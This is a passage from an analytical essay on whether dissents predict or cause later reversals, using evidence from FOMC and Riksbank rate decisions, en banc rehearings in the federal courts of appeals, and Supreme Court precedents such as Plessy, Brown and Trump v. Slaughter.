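Formal dissents were rare throughout that period and varied little from year to year. Hidden disagreement tracked the economy much more closely, increasing when inflation rose or unemployment fell. When Tsang and Yang applied the model to the minutes, stock and bond markets reacted to the disagreement it found, even after accounting for the general tone of the text. An institution that only counts formal dissents may therefore be missing a better warning in its own minutes. However, the score measures how much members disagreed, not which direction they favored. In the Greenspan study, the spread of opinion alone did not detectably help predict rates.

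### A good prediction is not a diagnosis

A committee that changes rates after a dissent may be responding to new data. It may also have planned all along to raise rates in small steps, in which case a dissent by a member who wanted to go faster will predict the next increase even though nobody has changed their mind.

Bätje, Eichler and Lähner (2016), in *Voting Power in the FOMC*, studied 2,609 interest rate preferences that members voiced between 1989 and 2008. They first estimated how much of each rate change was due to new staff forecasts of inflation and unemployment and to the momentum of earlier changes. They then checked whose preferences at one meeting best matched the unexplained part of the decision at the next. Longer-serving members' preferences matched it more closely. A change of mind should show up in this unexplained part, but so will any news that the forecasts left out.

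Bätje and colleagues call a close match "voting power", assuming that the member led the committee to the new rate. But a member who simply noticed a change in the economy early would get the same score. The researchers acknowledge that the causal link between dissents and later decisions is "less obvious" than the predictive one.

There is some reason to think dissenters persuade their colleagues. The former Fed governor Laurence Meyer wrote that "the seeds were sown at one meeting and harvested at the next", and that discussion could change his mind even when it was too late to change his vote. But the economists Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia, as summarised by Bätje and colleagues, have proposed a different explanation. If a committee wants broad agreement before it acts, it may keep the old rate even though many members already favour a new one. The dissents then reveal a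 change that is coming anyway. Gerlach-Kristen later found that at the Bank of England, only dissents by external members, who come from outside the Bank's staff, helped predict later policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every dissent has the same effect.

Few systematic studies seem to have examined whether dissenters were right. A single dissent usually concerns a quarter of a percentage point for a few weeks, which has almost no measurable effect on the economy, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the whole path of interest rates the dissenter would have chosen and estimate its effects. The answer would also depend on the economic model and on how much weight the researcher gives unemployment relative to inflation, which may be what the members were arguing about.

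Tsang and Yang provide the closest test. They compared hidden disagreement on the FOMC with an existing estimate of how far policy was from the best available, given the forecasts and the likely effects of a rate change. The two were strongly correlated, so the committee seems to disagree more when its policy is further from ideal, roughly as a warning signal should. This doesn't show that the dissenters wanted to move policy in the right direction, and some economic conditions may both divide a committee and make good policy difficult.

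### Lars Svensson and the Riksbank

The best-known argument about whether a central bank dissenter was right concerns Lars Svensson, an academic expert on inflation targeting and a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, from 2007 to 2013. Between July 2010 and July 2011, the bank's six-member board raised its main interest rate seven times, from 0.25% to 2%. Svensson repeatedly voted for lower rates, often with fellow deputy governor Karolina Ekholm. He argued that the bank's own forecasts showed inflation too low and unemployment too high to justify the increases. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve, with similar forecasts in mid-2010, was keeping its rate near zero.

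Members of the majority replied that the Swedish economy was recovering strongly, and it did grow by about 6% in 2010. They also worried about household debt. Svensson thought higher rates would do little to reduce debt and could make it harder to bear by holding down prices and incomes.

The bank began cutting rates in December 2011. Inflation was close to zero in 2013 and 2014, against a target of 2%, and unemployment stayed near 8%. The rate reached zero in October 2014 and went negative the following February.

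Later events largely vindicated the dissenters on inflation, but defenders of the majority can point to the European debt crisis, which worsened after most of the rate rises and hurt Swedish exports. Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, who reviewed the bank's policy for the Swedish parliament in 2016, thought the original increases were broadly defensible given the information available at the time. They were more critical of the bank's reliance on forecasts that kept overestimating inflation. Svensson disputed their account, arguing that the forecasts had pointed to lower rates from the start. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the 2010 decisions were bad or were reasonable but turned out badly, which can't be determined from later data alone.

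It is also unclear how much his dissents contributed to the reversal. Svensson left in May 2013, before the deepest cuts, and very low inflation would have put pressure on any board to cut rates. The board's membership also changed. In July 2014 the board cut the rate by half a point, although the governor, Stefan Ingves, wanted a smaller cut. The new members had access to both Svensson's published arguments and the inflation figures, so either could have influenced them.

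The case also shows the limits of voting skew. If two of six members vote for a rate a quarter of a point lower, the skew is about −0.08, which predicts a cut. In 2010 that prediction was repeatedly wrong about the next meeting, even though rates eventually fell further than almost anyone expected. Horváth and colleagues found Sweden's large dissents to be the most reliable of the five countries', but their Swedish data stop in early 2009. A voting record may be good at predicting the next decision but poor at identifying a long-lasting mistake, or the reverse.

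### The four dissents of April 2026

On 29 April 2026 the FOMC voted 8 to 4 to leave its rate at 3.5% to 3.75%. Four members had last dissented at the same meeting in October 1992, according to Trading Economics' *Fed Policymakers Suggest Rates May Need to Rise* (2026). The Federal Reserve's statement (2026) records that Stephen Miran wanted a quarter-point cut, while Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan agreed with the rate but objected to an "easing bias" in the statement. The committee had kept a reference to "additional adjustments", which after a run of cuts suggested that the next move would be another cut.

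The committee then did the following:

| 2026 meeting | Decision | Vote | What dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Hold | 8–4 | One wanted a cut; three wanted the easing bias removed |
| June | Hold, easing bias removed | 12–0 | |
| July | Hold | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan wanted a quarter-point rise |
| September | Quarter-point rise | 12–0 | |
| October | Hold | 10–2 | Hammack and Lisa Cook wanted a quarter-point rise |

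In April, only Miran voted for a different rate, so the voting skew was about −0.02. That pointed towards a cut, but the next change was a rise. The useful information was in the one-sentence reasons for the other three dissents, which a calculation based on votes alone would have left out. By July the same three members were voting for a higher rate, and the skew of about +0.06 correctly pointed to the September rise.

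The April dissents were also more surprising than the July ones. Markets saw around a 30% chance of a rate rise by early 2027, according to the Federal Reserve's April minutes, and the typical respondent to the Fed's own survey still expected two cuts over the following year. Before the July meeting, Fed staff reported that markets had already fully priced in a rise by September, so traders learned relatively little about the direction of policy from the July dissents.

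The three April dissenters got the change of wording they wanted at the next meeting, but it is much less certain that they caused it. The committee had already debated the easing bias at its two previous meetings, according to Douglass's *Chairman Powell Retreats to the Shadows*, a note for an investment adviser. Jerome Powell, then the Chair, said that support for more neutral wording had grown between March and April. The April minutes, quoted by Trading Economics, record that "many participants" would have preferred to drop the language. Only three members dissented over it, so the others evidently had no vote or accepted the statement.

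A new Chair, Kevin Warsh, had also taken over by June. The Federal Reserve's statement that month was far shorter than April's and omitted the easing bias along with much else. Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*, thought this probably reflected Warsh's influence, since he had criticized the Fed for commenting too broadly on the economy. Warsh might have removed the easing bias even if nobody had dissented in April.

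The September rise is a slightly better candidate for a correction. Warsh said then that inflation "is too high and has been for too long", which sounds like an admission that policy had been too loose. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports that the official projections had changed little since June, with the median 2026 forecast going from 3.6% to 3.7% for inflation and from 4.3% to 4.1% for unemployment. Since the inflation forecast barely changed, some members may have reconsidered what to do about inflation they already expected. But the stronger job market gave them another reason to act, and waiting from July to September to see whether it would last was not necessarily a mistake.

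Even if the dissenters did change the committee's mind, they may not have improved its policy. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reported that by November nearly all officials expected another quarter-point rise in December. A December rise would be more evidence that the April dissenters had predicted the committee's direction. But rate changes can take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, so judging whether the dissenters were right about the economy will require inflation and employment figures from 2027 and later.

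## How a judge's dissent brings a decision up for review

Judges rarely get to reconsider a case unless a higher court agrees to reopen it, whereas a dissenter at a central bank can wait a few weeks for the committee's next vote. Higher courts reopen very few cases. In its 2024 term, the US Supreme Court received 3,856 petitions and heard argument in 73 of those cases, or 1.9%, according to SCOTUSblog.

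The federal courts of appeals face the same shortage of time. After a three-judge panel rules, the losing side can ask for en banc review, a rehearing by the full court. The court's active judges vote on whether to grant it, and they grant it for about 1% of published decisions. They can't study every case closely, so they look for signs that one is worth rehearing. A dissent is a useful sign because it comes from a judge who has already studied the case.

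### A model of dissent as whistleblowing

In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014), Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec worked out when this clue is useful. Their model has a panel majority, a third judge who might dissent, and a higher court. All know one another's preferences, but only the panel's judges know the facts of the case. The panel "complies" if it rules as the higher court would have ruled on those facts. A non-compliant ruling is therefore a mistake only by the higher court's standards, though this is probably as workable a definition of judicial error as any.

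Suppose the case concerns a police search, and we can place every search on a scale from 0 (barely intrusive) to 1 (extremely intrusive). The panel majority would like to rule every search unlawful, while the higher court objects only to those above 0.8. They disagree about everything in between. To the higher court, striking down a search at 0.1 is a serious error, and striking down one at 0.7 is a trivial one. The case then goes as follows:

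1. The majority rules. If it upholds the search, the higher court leaves the ruling alone, since it would uphold any search that such a strict panel accepts.
2. If the majority strikes the search down, the third judge decides whether to dissent. Dissenting takes effort, and a reversal may embarrass the whole panel, including her. She dissents if (her gain from a reversal − her share of the embarrassment) × (the increase in the chance of review) is greater than the cost of dissenting.
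3. The higher court sees the ruling and any dissent, but not the facts. It reviews the case if the expected benefit exceeds the cost in time. That cost varies, and the panel can't predict it. A review reveals the facts, and the higher court reverses if it disagrees with the ruling.

The third judge in this model never raises a false alarm, because she gains nothing from a review that ends with the higher court agreeing with the majority. But the more often she dissents, the less reason each dissent gives the higher court to review the case. If she dissents only from rulings on searches between 0.2 and 0.4, the average case is at 0.3, and the higher court expects to gain 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from a review. If she dissents from all rulings between 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the expected gain drops to 0.3. The higher court still knows that the panel got it wrong, but it can infer less about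 whether the error was serious enough to be worth its time.

### How easy dissent can backfire

The majority also thinks ahead. Let *q* be the chance of review, *x* the position of the search on the scale, and *ε* the penalty for being reversed. Defying the higher court gains the majority *x* if there is no review and costs it *ε* if there is one, so it defies when

*x* > *ε* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

A higher chance of review makes the majority comply in more cases. The table shows the model's results for a penalty of 0.8 and a review cost that could be anything from 0 to 1, both of which Beim and colleagues use for illustration. In these results, searches are spread evenly along the scale.

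| The third judge is willing to dissent from | Disputed cases decided the higher court's way | Chance of review if she dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | |
| Wrong rulings on searches below 0.44 | 55% | 36% |
| Every wrong ruling | 35% | 26% |

In the middle row she never dissents, because the majority gives way in every case where she would. But the majority cares more about the more intrusive searches. Above 0.44 it would risk review even if the higher court knew all the facts, since that court might be too busy to act. Dissents in those cases can't change the ruling, and they mix trivial errors in with serious ones, which makes the higher court less responsive to all dissents. The majority then starts to defy the higher court in cases between 0.28 and 0.44, where it used to comply.

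The higher court is therefore better off if dissenting has some drawback for the judge. Even a judge who shares the higher court's views exactly would dissent too readily. She decides after the majority has ruled, when the error in front of her may well seem worth reporting, and she ignores how her readiness to dissent makes dissent less of a threat in other cases. Some judges have noticed this problem, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who warned of the "danger of crying wolf too often". Judges' aversion to dissent may do some good by keeping dissents rare.

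The result depends on the higher court being free to ignore a dissent. If it had to review every one, frequent dissents would use up its time but would not weaken the threat. Beim and colleagues also assume that the law is clear and that the panel can only rule one way or the other, which leaves out compromises over an opinion's wording.

### Testing the model on en banc review

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec tested the model's predictions on en banc review in the federal courts of appeals in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016). En banc review suits this test because it exists largely to correct panels' errors, whereas the Supreme Court takes cases mostly to settle the law.

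The researchers collected the panel decisions from 1986 to 2002 that a full court had agreed to rehear, leaving out some with missing information, and added a random sample of decisions that were not reheard. This gave them 5,589 decisions, 792 of which were reheard. Reheard cases made up 14% of the data but only about 1% of all panel decisions, so the researchers weighted each case to restore the true proportions.

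They scored each judge from liberal to conservative, based on the politics of the president who appointed the judge or of senators from the judge's home state. They used the middle judge's score as the score for the panel, and did the same for the full court. If the panel was more liberal than the full court, they labelled the panel's most conservative member the potential whistleblower, whether or not that judge dissented. If the panel was more conservative, they gave the label to its most liberal member.

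The model applies only to rulings that the full court has reason to distrust, which Beim and colleagues call "suspicious", such as a liberal ruling from a panel more liberal than the full court. They used a weighted logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a rehearing varied with whether a whistleblower dissented and with the ideological distances between the whistleblower, the panel and the full court. They also controlled for dissents by other judges and for whether the panel had reversed the lower court.

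| Suspicious decisions | Chance of rehearing if unanimous | If the whistleblower dissented (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower has the same score as the panel's middle judge | 0.9% | 17% (10–26%) |
| Whistleblower is as far from that judge as possible | below 0.9% | 3% (1–5%) |
| Panel is as far from the full court as possible | 5% | 51% (28–71%) |
| Panel is further from the full court than about three-quarters of panels | 0.7% | 11% (8–16%) |
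| Panel has the same score as the full court | 0.3% | 4% (2–6%) |

The first two rows support the model's least obvious prediction, that a conservative court will pay more attention to a dissent from a liberal ruling when it comes from a judge about as liberal as the majority. Dissents from such judges were much more likely to lead to a rehearing than dissents from more conservative ones. A judge who would normally welcome a liberal result probably objects because something has gone badly wrong, whereas a very conservative judge might have objected to almost any liberal ruling.

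A dissent also raised the chance of a rehearing more when the panel was further from the full court. It added about 3 percentage points when the two were close, about 10 points when the panel was further from its court than about three-quarters of panels, and about 46 points at the greatest distance. The 46-point estimate describes an extreme panel, however, and its interval is wide.

Hard or important cases may attract both dissents and rehearings, so the dissent itself might have had no effect. Beim and colleagues reply that courts of appeals assign judges to panels at random, so the dissenter's politics should not matter if dissents merely accompany important cases. The dissenter's politics did matter, but only where the model predicts. When the ruling was not suspicious, a dissent still made a rehearing more likely, but the dissenter's distance from the majority made no difference.

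This is good evidence that a dissenter's leanings carry information, but weaker evidence that the dissent itself caused the rehearing. Judges are randomly assigned to panels, but they choose when to dissent. A judge whose leanings are close to the majority's presumably dissents only from the worst rulings, and the rest of the court might have noticed those anyway from the losing side's petition. The dissent probably still has some effect, because it gives busy colleagues a ready-made account of what the panel got wrong.

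Full courts reversed 68% of the decisions they reheard. Among suspicious decisions, they reversed more often when the whistleblower had dissented than when the panel was unanimous. But they sometimes upheld a decision despite a dissent, whereas the model predicts that they would always reverse.

### Whose mistakes get corrected

A full court's politics affect which cases it chooses to rehear. In *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review* (2014), Beim and Kastellec studied death penalty appeals from 1983 to 2012. A panel of three Republican appointees was 28 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence than a panel of three Democratic appointees. Full courts were more likely to rehear a liberal decision with a dissent than a conservative decision with one, especially where Republican appointees held the majority. A liberal judge's dissent was therefore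 less likely to get a prisoner a rehearing than a conservative judge's dissent was to get one for the state. In en banc review, dissents help the court's current majority find and correct what it regards as mistakes.

The same study suggests that a count of dissents understates their influence. Panels with appointees of both parties quite often ruled against their majority's usual preferences, and when they did, hardly anyone dissented. The lone judge from the other party had already got the result he or she wanted, perhaps because the others were persuaded or because they feared a dissent and a rehearing.

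### What the Supreme Court accepts and refuses

Dissents also seem to help cases reach the Supreme Court. Epstein and colleagues compared 650 petitions that the Court granted in its 1986 to 1993 terms with a random sample of 705 that it refused. After weighting the samples, they estimated that the Court granted 9.0% of petitions when an appeals judge had dissented and 1.7% when the panel was unanimous. They did not control for anything else that might make the Court more likely to take a case, such as appeals courts disagreeing about the law.

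*The “Odd Party Out” Theory of Certiorari* (Bonica, Chilton and Sen, 2020) did control for other features of a case, although not directly for such disagreements. It covers 17,871 petitions from 2003 to 2015. The Court granted 6.6% of them, counting those it sent straight back to the lower court to reconsider. A dissent in the lower court added between 3.9 and 5.5 percentage points to a petition's chance of success, depending on the controls. Coming from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, added more than 40 points. The Solicitor General's lawyers are skilled and the justices know them well, but their petitions may also succeed partly because they are rare, as the whistleblower model predicts, since the office filed only about 0.5% of the total.

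Dissents in the lower court are much more common among cases the Court accepts than among those it refuses. Empirical SCOTUS's *Loud Voices From Below* (2017) found them in about a quarter of the cases on the Court's docket since 2011. No equally direct count seems to exist for refused cases, but Bonica and colleagues report a lower-court dissent in 7.2% of all the petitions they studied, about 93% of which the Court refused. The share among refused petitions was therefore at most 7.7%, and would be about 6% if a quarter of the granted petitions had a dissent. This suggests that dissents are three or four times as common among accepted cases, but the estimate is rough because the two sources cover different sets of cases.

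### Why reversal rates can mislead

A simpler way to judge dissenters is to check whether higher courts reverse divided decisions more often than unanimous ones. Two legal commentaries do this for the Illinois Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Is The Supreme Court More Likely To Reverse When There's A Dissent* (2021) covers criminal cases, and Illinois Lawyer Now's *Is the Supreme Court More Likely to Reverse When There's a Dissent* (2021) covers civil ones.

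| Illinois Supreme Court | Reversed after a dissent below | Reversed after a unanimous decision |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases, 1990–2020 | 65.6% | 47.2% |
| Criminal cases, 2010–2020 | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Civil cases, 2000–2009 | 61.4% | 53.2% |

This modest gap disappears at the US Supreme Court, where Empirical SCOTUS found that the side asking for review won 60% to 70% of the time whether or not a judge had dissented in the lower court.

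These figures include only the cases that the higher court chose to hear, and judges tend to choose cases they expect to reverse. They usually take a unanimous decision only if something else about it looks wrong, so the unanimous decisions they review are much more doubtful than the ones they leave alone. The figures therefore don't show that dissenters are barely better than chance at spotting errors.

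A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a court receives 100 petitions against divided decisions and 900 against unanimous ones. If it heard them all, it would reverse 30% of the divided decisions and 5% of the unanimous ones. But it has time to hear only 40 cases, and it is fairly good at picking out bad decisions.

| | Petitions | Would be reversed if heard | Heard | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
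| Divided | 100 | 30 (30%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Unanimous | 900 | 45 (5%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |

The court agreed to hear 20% of cases in which a judge had dissented and about 2% of the others. These rates are more useful than the reversal rates in the last column, which are identical even though a divided decision is six times as likely to be wrong in the court's view.

The Illinois figures could also mislead in the other direction. If the justices accept some divided cases just to settle a disputed point of law, they will uphold more of them, and the gap will shrink for reasons unrelated to the dissenters' accuracy. A court also cannot ignore unanimous decisions. Mondaq's *How Often Does the Supreme Court Review Unanimous Criminal Decisions* reports that divided decisions made up 26% of the Illinois court's criminal cases in 1991 and under 2% in 1996. Most of the errors it corrected in those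 years must have been in decisions from which no appellate judge had dissented.

The en banc study avoids this problem when it estimates the chance of a rehearing, because it includes decisions that were not reheard, but its reversal rates have the same weakness as the Illinois rates.

### What this route needs

A dissent can work this way only if someone other than the original majority has the power to reverse the decision. When a full court of a dozen judges votes on a rehearing, the two who formed the panel's majority can take part, but their colleagues can outvote them. The FOMC has no equivalent, so its dissenters have to persuade the people who have just outvoted them or wait for new members.

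The reviewer also needs to know the dissenter's usual leanings. This is easy with federal judges, who sign their dissents and have public voting records. Without the name, the reviewer couldn't tell a habitual objector from someone who almost always agrees with the majority. In the en banc data, the chance of a rehearing was 3% or 17% depending on a roughly similar difference between dissenters. An institution that wants to protect its dissenters could withhold the name but tell the reviewer how often the person objects and whether the objections usually favour more caution or less.

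## How Supreme Court dissents are used to overturn precedent

Nobody can appeal a US Supreme Court decision. Congress can undo some decisions by changing a statute, as it did after Ginsburg's dissent in the pay-discrimination case, but on most constitutional questions a dissenting justice has to wait for a later majority. That can take decades, so dissenters often write for future justices.

### Drafting the rule early

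In 1983 the Court struck down several restrictions on abortion in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented and proposed a more lenient test, which asked whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on the right to an abortion. Nine years later she and two colleagues wrote the controlling opinion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which adopted a version of her test and overruled part of the *Akron* decision. Her dissent had kept a worked-out rule on file. But O'Connor was still on the Court to argue for it in person, so the written version may have added little. (The Court overruled *Casey* along with *Roe* in 2022.)

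Hinkle and Nelson, political scientists who studied which dissents later majorities cite, use her dissent as an example of memorable writing. SCOTUSblog reports that it had 55 negative emotional words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. These counts may be high partly because the dissent is long. Hinkle and Nelson also found no detectable difference in influence between justices who ended with a curt "I dissent" and those who dissented "respectfully".

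The usual argument for overruling precedents comes from a dissent. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the Court should be readier to overrule its constitutional decisions than its other ones, because Congress can easily fix its misreading of a statute but not of the Constitution. Lawyers and justices now treat this as settled doctrine, according to Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015). *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* examined cases in which somebody had asked the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts to depart from a precedent, and found only inconclusive evidence that constitutional precedents were more vulnerable than others. So majorities can quote a dissent for decades without it having much effect on their decisions.

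Citations are an even worse guide to influence in older cases. Before 1937, Krishnakumar argues, the Court avoided citing past dissents because it feared that admitting errors would damage its authority. Later justices were more willing to borrow from them, and sometimes adopted a dissent's principle before the Court had overruled the original decision. Even then, most dissents got little attention. Krishnakumar calls a dissent "canonical" if Supreme Court opinions have referred to it favourably at least ten times, and few other dissents had more than three or four such references. Brandeis's 1928 dissent against warrantless wiretapping, by contrast, had been cited in 37 cases by 1999.

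### How often the Court changes its mind

Later majorities have cited roughly one in six dissents without criticizing them, but reversals are much rarer. The table uses Pew Research Center's counts and combines the earliest periods.

| Supreme Court terms | Rulings | Rulings that overturned an earlier one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791–1924 | 16,427 | 36 | 0.2% |
| 1925–1944 | 3,295 | 36 | 1.1% |
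| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% |
| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% |

The overall rate is under 1%, but the Court has overturned precedents about seven times as often since 1925 as it did before. Published dissents also became far more common in the twentieth century, but they didn't necessarily cause the reversals. A 1925 law gave the justices much more freedom to choose their cases, and they have since spent more time on disputed questions, which are likely to produce both dissents and reversals.

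These counts also suggest that most citations of dissents are unrelated to overturning precedent. The Court has overturned precedent in 200 rulings since 1925. Even if each ruling had cited two different dissents, that would account for only 400 of the 923 dissents in Hinkle and Nelson's count.

The average delay before the Supreme Court reverses a precedent is 29 years over its whole history, but was about 38 years in the most recent 20 terms. Justices serve for around two decades, so most of those who heard the original arguments have left by the time of a typical reversal. A written dissent is most useful when nobody is left to explain what the minority thought.

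Majorities seem to look for old dissents when they overturn a precedent. Feldman counted the separate opinions from earlier cases that majorities cited in the 2016 to 2018 terms, and three of the cases with the most such citations overturned a precedent. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), Justice Clarence Thomas cited two of the dissents from *Nevada v. Hall*, the 1979 decision he was overruling. But majorities cited more concurrences (111), in which a justice agrees with the result but adds something or gives different reasons, than dissents (83). They also cited 20 opinions that were partly each.

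### Telling lawyers what to argue next

A dissenter can also advise lawyers on how to win the next case. Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, argue that a dissenter can do this by finding an issue that divides the majority. They concentrate on disputes over state and federal power, where the justices' positions often don't line up with their other views. In a 2005 case about medical marijuana, O'Connor disliked California's policy but voted to let the state keep it, while Justice John Paul Stevens liked the policy but voted the other way.

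The main example is a dispute that began with a 1911 will, in which Augustus Bacon, a US senator, left the city of Macon, Georgia, a park for white people only. The city later let Black residents in. When the park's board sued, the city handed the park to private trustees so that they could segregate it again. The Supreme Court ruled in *Evans v. Newton* (1966) that the park was public in character and could not be segregated. Justice Hugo Black dissented, saying that Georgia's courts should decide what happened to a Georgia trust. Bacon's heirs then asked for the land back, arguing that his plan had become impossible, and the Georgia courts agreed. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970) the Supreme Court upheld their decision, and Black wrote the majority opinion.

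Baird and Jacobi think Black's dissent may have inspired the heirs to sue. Three members of the 1966 majority, Earl Warren, Tom Clark and Abe Fortas, had left the Court by 1970. Baird and Jacobi count only one, which would make it look as if the dissent's argument had won over justices from the old majority. Only seven justices voted in 1970, because one of the three seats was empty and Clark's successor took no part. The three original dissenters and the new Chief Justice, Warren Burger, could therefore form a majority of four without persuading anyone from the old one, although Justice Byron White did join them. The Court also left its 1966 ruling in place and decided a different question.

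The broader evidence is more persuasive. Baird and Jacobi studied the 1953 to 1985 terms and identified dissents that relied on the balance between state and federal power when the majority had not mentioned it. In policy areas with more of these dissents, the Court later decided more cases on that basis, and its decisions moved towards the dissenters' politics. This happened after both liberal and conservative dissents. Some of the pattern could arise because lawyers were already making these arguments, which would appear in dissents at first and win cases later. But the pattern fits the idea that lawyers read dissents for advice.

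### Narrow majorities and fragile precedents

The number of dissenters may matter as well as what they write. Benjamin and Desmarais, in *Standing the Test of Time*, followed 7,181 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 2008 terms and recorded how later courts had treated them by the end of 2008. The Court had overruled about 3%. (Pew's percentages are lower partly because they count the rulings that do the overturning.)

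Their regressions covered 5,793 of these decisions and included the size of the majority and its ideological breadth (the distance between its most liberal and most conservative members). They also controlled for factors such as the number of outside briefs, the complexity of the case and the time since the decision. Their estimates imply that each extra justice in the majority reduced the chance of a later overruling by about 19%. If a 5–4 decision had a 4% chance, a similar 9–0 decision would have about a 1.8% chance. Each concurring opinion raised the chance by about a third, perhaps because concurrences reveal that the majority disagreed about its reasons.

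A majority's ideological breadth also seemed to protect its decision from being overruled. Among majorities of the same size, the chance of an overruling was 50% to 70% lower if the members came from across the ideological spectrum than if they were close together. That compares extreme cases, however, and the evidence for breadth is weaker than the evidence for size. Decisions with larger majorities did better on all five measures of negative treatment, but those with broader majorities did better on only three, using a fairly lenient statistical test.

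Benjamin and Desmarais also tested the ideological breadth of the dissenting side, but it made no significant difference once they accounted for the majority's breadth. A precedent opposed by an unusual alliance of liberals and conservatives was apparently no more fragile than one opposed by four like-minded justices. The two kinds of breadth are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate, and neither measures how good the dissenters' arguments were.

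These results still make dissent a useful warning, because a small majority usually means several dissenters. It is less clear why decisions with small majorities are overturned more often. Later judges may take a close vote as a sign of weakness, or justices who have to win over more colleagues may write more moderate opinions that give later courts less to object to. Benjamin and Desmarais say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

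### What *Brown* took from Harlan

Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* is the most famous example of a dissent whose position later became law. In 1896 seven justices upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and predicted that the decision would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*.

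In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools. Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion did not cite Harlan's dissent. Warren found the history of the Fourteenth Amendment inconclusive and relied on the importance of education in modern life. He drew on two 1950 decisions about graduate schools, in which the Court had considered hard-to-measure factors such as a school's reputation and a student's chance to talk with classmates. He also cited psychological research to support his conclusion that segregation made Black children feel inferior.

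Warren's argument was narrower than Harlan's objection to the state sorting citizens by race at all. Warren said only that "separate but equal" had no place in public education. The Court extended the ruling to buses, beaches and parks over the next few years, mostly in brief orders with little explanation.

Harlan would also have been an awkward authority on schools. In 1899 he wrote the Court's unanimous opinion in *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education*, which let a Georgia county close its Black high school while continuing to support one for white girls. In *Brown*, Warren distinguished that case by saying that nobody in it had challenged segregation itself.

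Harlan's dissent probably had more influence on the lawyers. In a 1953 brief, the team challenging segregation said it was their "dedicated belief" that the Constitution is color blind. But they had also spent years winning smaller cases, and none of the justices from 1896 remained on the Court. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who seems to have been reluctant to overrule *Plessy*, died between the first and second arguments in *Brown*. The decision in *Brown* came 58 years after Harlan's dissent, and it probably would not have taken much longer without him.

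When the Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, Roberts's majority opinion quoted the color-blind passage from Harlan's dissent. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, also claimed Harlan for her side, which shows that people who disagree about what an old dissent meant can still cite it as authority.

### *Slaughter* and the missing dissent

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that the President could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause required by statute. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which had upheld that requirement in 1935. *Humphrey's* was unanimous, so the new majority had no dissent from that case to draw on.

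Justice Antonin Scalia wrote a well-known dissent in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court voted seven to one to uphold a law that limited the removal of independent counsels, who investigated senior officials. He argued that the Constitution gives the President all of the executive power, and that prosecuting crimes is plainly part of it.

The *Slaughter* majority cited that dissent twice, but not for its main argument. Roberts first quoted Scalia's remark that the Court had "swept" *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". He then cited the dissent alongside the *Morrison* majority to show that the Court had long recognized the FTC's powers as executive. He used two other dissents in much the same way. In a 1989 dissent, Scalia discussed how little *Humphrey's* still allowed. In a 1952 dissent, Justice Robert Jackson compared the word "quasi", on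 which *Humphrey's* depended, to a bedspread hiding "a disordered bed".

All four citations support the claim that the reasoning in *Humphrey's* had already collapsed. To argue that the President must be able to remove officials, Roberts relied on debates in the first Congress, *Myers v. United States* (1926), and the Court's rulings from 2010 and 2020. Without Scalia's *Morrison* dissent, the opinion would have lost a good line but very little of its argument.

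Scalia's line also meant something different in 1988. He was criticizing his colleagues for abandoning the limits in *Humphrey's*, which had at least kept purely executive officials under the President's control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, wrote that *Morrison* had "applied and expanded" *Humphrey's*. The two sides thus disagreed about whether *Morrison* had weakened or strengthened *Humphrey's*.

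Scalia's dissent in *Morrison* may have had more influence through its readers than through the *Slaughter* opinion. Conservative law students and lawyers had been reading it for nearly 40 years, and some of them became judges. This influence is plausible but hard to measure. *Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison*, and the independent counsel law that Scalia objected to ended because Congress let it lapse in 1999.

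Most of the visible weakening of *Humphrey's* came from majority opinions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts at first applied the precedent broadly, but in more recent decisions they narrowed it and questioned whether it had held up. President Trump then created a test case by firing two commissioners in March 2025. Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed all three dissenters.

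### New judges or old arguments

That split suggests a simpler explanation for reversals, in which presidents appoint new justices who overturn decisions they dislike. Those justices would then cite old dissents when they already had the votes.

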